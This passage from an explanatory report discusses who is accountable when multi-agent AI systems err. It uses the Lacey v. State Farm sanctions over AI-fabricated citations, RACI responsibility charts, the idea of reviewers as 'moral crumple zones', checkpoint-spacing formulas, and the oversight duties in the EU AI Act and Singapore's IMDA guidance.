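Wilner could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. The same day, K&L Gates sent a revised brief that left out those two citations but still contained about six other errors from the AI tools. An associate thanked Wilner for catching citations that had been "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. Wilner learned what had happened only after he ordered a fuller explanation and received sworn statements and the outline.

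He found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith", and he considered the second filing perhaps the worst part. He struck out Lacey's additional briefs and refused her access to the documents she had sought, although she was not at fault. He ordered the two firms, but not Lacey, to pay State Farm $31,100: about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer because he found their admissions and apologies sincere.

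With a note reading "AI-generated, citations not checked", K&L Gates would have known what it was receiving. In a system of agents, the equivalent is a handoff field that records the source of each claim and whether anyone has verified it. The firm would still have had to check the citations, because under the federal rules a lawyer who files a document certifies its legal arguments after a reasonable inquiry, whoever did the research.

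In the revised brief, the lawyers removed the two errors that Wilner had pointed out but did not look for their common source. An agent that receives an error message about one field could make the same mistake, correcting that field and resubmitting the rest. A record of the outline's origin would have given the lawyers a reason to check all 27 citations.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame someone else. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The lawyer who wrote the outline could have argued that the firm filing the brief should have checked it, and the firm could have said that it trusted a colleague's research. In the end, both admitted fault instead.

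Systems of agents make such excuses easier. Medsker and Virmani describe "distributed causation", in which no single party controls every step that leads to the harm. They also object to blaming a failure on the system's autonomy, because people chose its goals, set its permissions and approved its use. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for wrongly telling a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip.

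Wilner avoided the problem by making the firms liable "jointly and severally". State Farm could collect the full amount from either firm, and the firms would have to divide the cost between themselves. Wilner did not need to decide whether the decisive error was writing the outline or failing to check it. The blame rules in Who&When and TraceElephant can differ on that choice.

Courts or contracts could apply the same approach to the loan workflow, so that an applicant would not have to find out which company's agent had misread a payslip. This could be unfair to a small supplier that contributed little to the error but had to pay first and recover the money later. The companies would also still need the logs to find out what to repair.

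### One owner and a responsibility chart

Another remedy is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) adapts the RACI chart, a common management tool, to teams of people and agents. Whoever is "responsible" does the task, and whoever is "accountable" delegates it and checks the result. Others are "consulted" for advice or "informed" of progress. An agent may be responsible for a task only if at least one human is accountable for it.

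A chart for the bank could look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the income | Reading agent | Loan officer | None | Credit manager |
| Assess the risk | Scoring agent | Credit manager | Loan officer | Compliance team |
| Write the letter | Drafting agent | Loan officer | Credit manager | Compliance team |

The chart shows who must check the income figure before the scoring agent uses it, but nobody in it is accountable for the whole workflow. If the reading agent reports income before tax and the scoring agent expects income after tax, the loan officer and the credit manager could each approve a result that looks correct. The bank therefore also needs one named owner with the authority to change or stop the workflow. Ronanki's rule requires "at least one" accountable person per task, so a chart could name five people for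 one task and bring back the problem of many hands.

Ronanki illustrates the method with a hypothetical software project and had not yet tested it. A company that develops a high-risk system on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer. Ronanki's suggestion that a company building agents on another company's model has the duties of a deployer is therefore incomplete.

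IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies against relying on an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They need to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and where problems go next. They also need a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing the cases in which people override a system. If a loan officer has approved 5,000 scores and rejected none, the officer may not be reading them, although the scores may also be excellent.

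### When the reviewer takes the blame

Requiring a human signature can leave the person who signs worse off. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as part of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the organisation that designed the system. Medsker and Virmani warn that companies market systems as autonomous while exposing the workers who correct them to liability.

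Even well-intentioned reviewers have limits. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all, although reviewers often cannot tell how a model reached its result. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* draws on psychological research to argue that more accurate systems can be harder to supervise, because people who trust a system more are less likely to notice its failures. After seeing 500 correct scores in a row, a bank officer will probably check the next one less carefully.

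Some errors cannot be detected from the material the reviewer receives. Li and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a scientific paper, which can look identical to a real one unless someone searches the literature. They state the general result that if two runs leave the same record but only one has gone wrong, no checker who reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding a second checker with the same record does not help. In the skylight claim, an employee who saw only the agents' summaries could not have known that the cover began in March.

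An organisation should either give reviewers what a check requires or not hold them responsible for it. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act. If the record cannot settle a question, someone has to get information from elsewhere, such as the original policy schedule. A reviewer assigned 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. An organisation that sets that workload, or withholds the schedule, should answer for the errors that follow.

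By this standard, the lawyers in *Lacey* had no excuse, because they could have looked up every cited decision, which is how Wilner found the false ones. Even so, his order made the firms pay rather than the individual lawyers, which is fitting because several people could have prevented the failure.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each step is right with a probability of at least p, provided that all earlier steps were right. If the chance that a whole stretch of work is right must be at least τ before anyone checks it, the longest permissible stretch is

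L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down to a whole number of steps

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps. But a 50% chance of an error-free stretch is a low target for high-stakes work. Raising τ to 0.9 allows only two steps, so the four agents in the skylight claim would need a check halfway through.

The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. If a reviewer corrects a wrong result with probability q and never spoils a right one, the chance that at least one of k checks leaves an error in place is at most

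1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ) × q]ᵏ

With 100 steps, p = 0.95 and a check at least every 13 steps, eight checks are needed. A reviewer who catches 99% of the errors keeps this risk below 4%. If the reviewer catches only 80%, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 56%. In the formula, q is the minimum share of errors the reviewer catches, and it is fixed. A tired or overconfident reviewer may fall below that minimum, so an organisation would have to measure q by planting known errors among the files.

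### Singapore's framework

IMDA's 2026 framework for agentic AI deals with many of the same problems, but it is voluntary guidance. It is written specifically for agents and is available now, whereas the EU's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to who provides a system and who deploys it, whereas IMDA asks the organisations to divide the duties in advance. IMDA's PwC example resembles a responsibility chart with a single owner. A similar arrangement would help the bank assign tasks that the Act leaves to the deployer.

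In the framework's Dayos example, the company kept its agent away from the riskiest IT requests, so no employee had to sign off the agent's work on them and risk being blamed for its errors. Before a bank makes its loan officers sign for the scoring agent's results, it could likewise ask whether they can realistically review those results.
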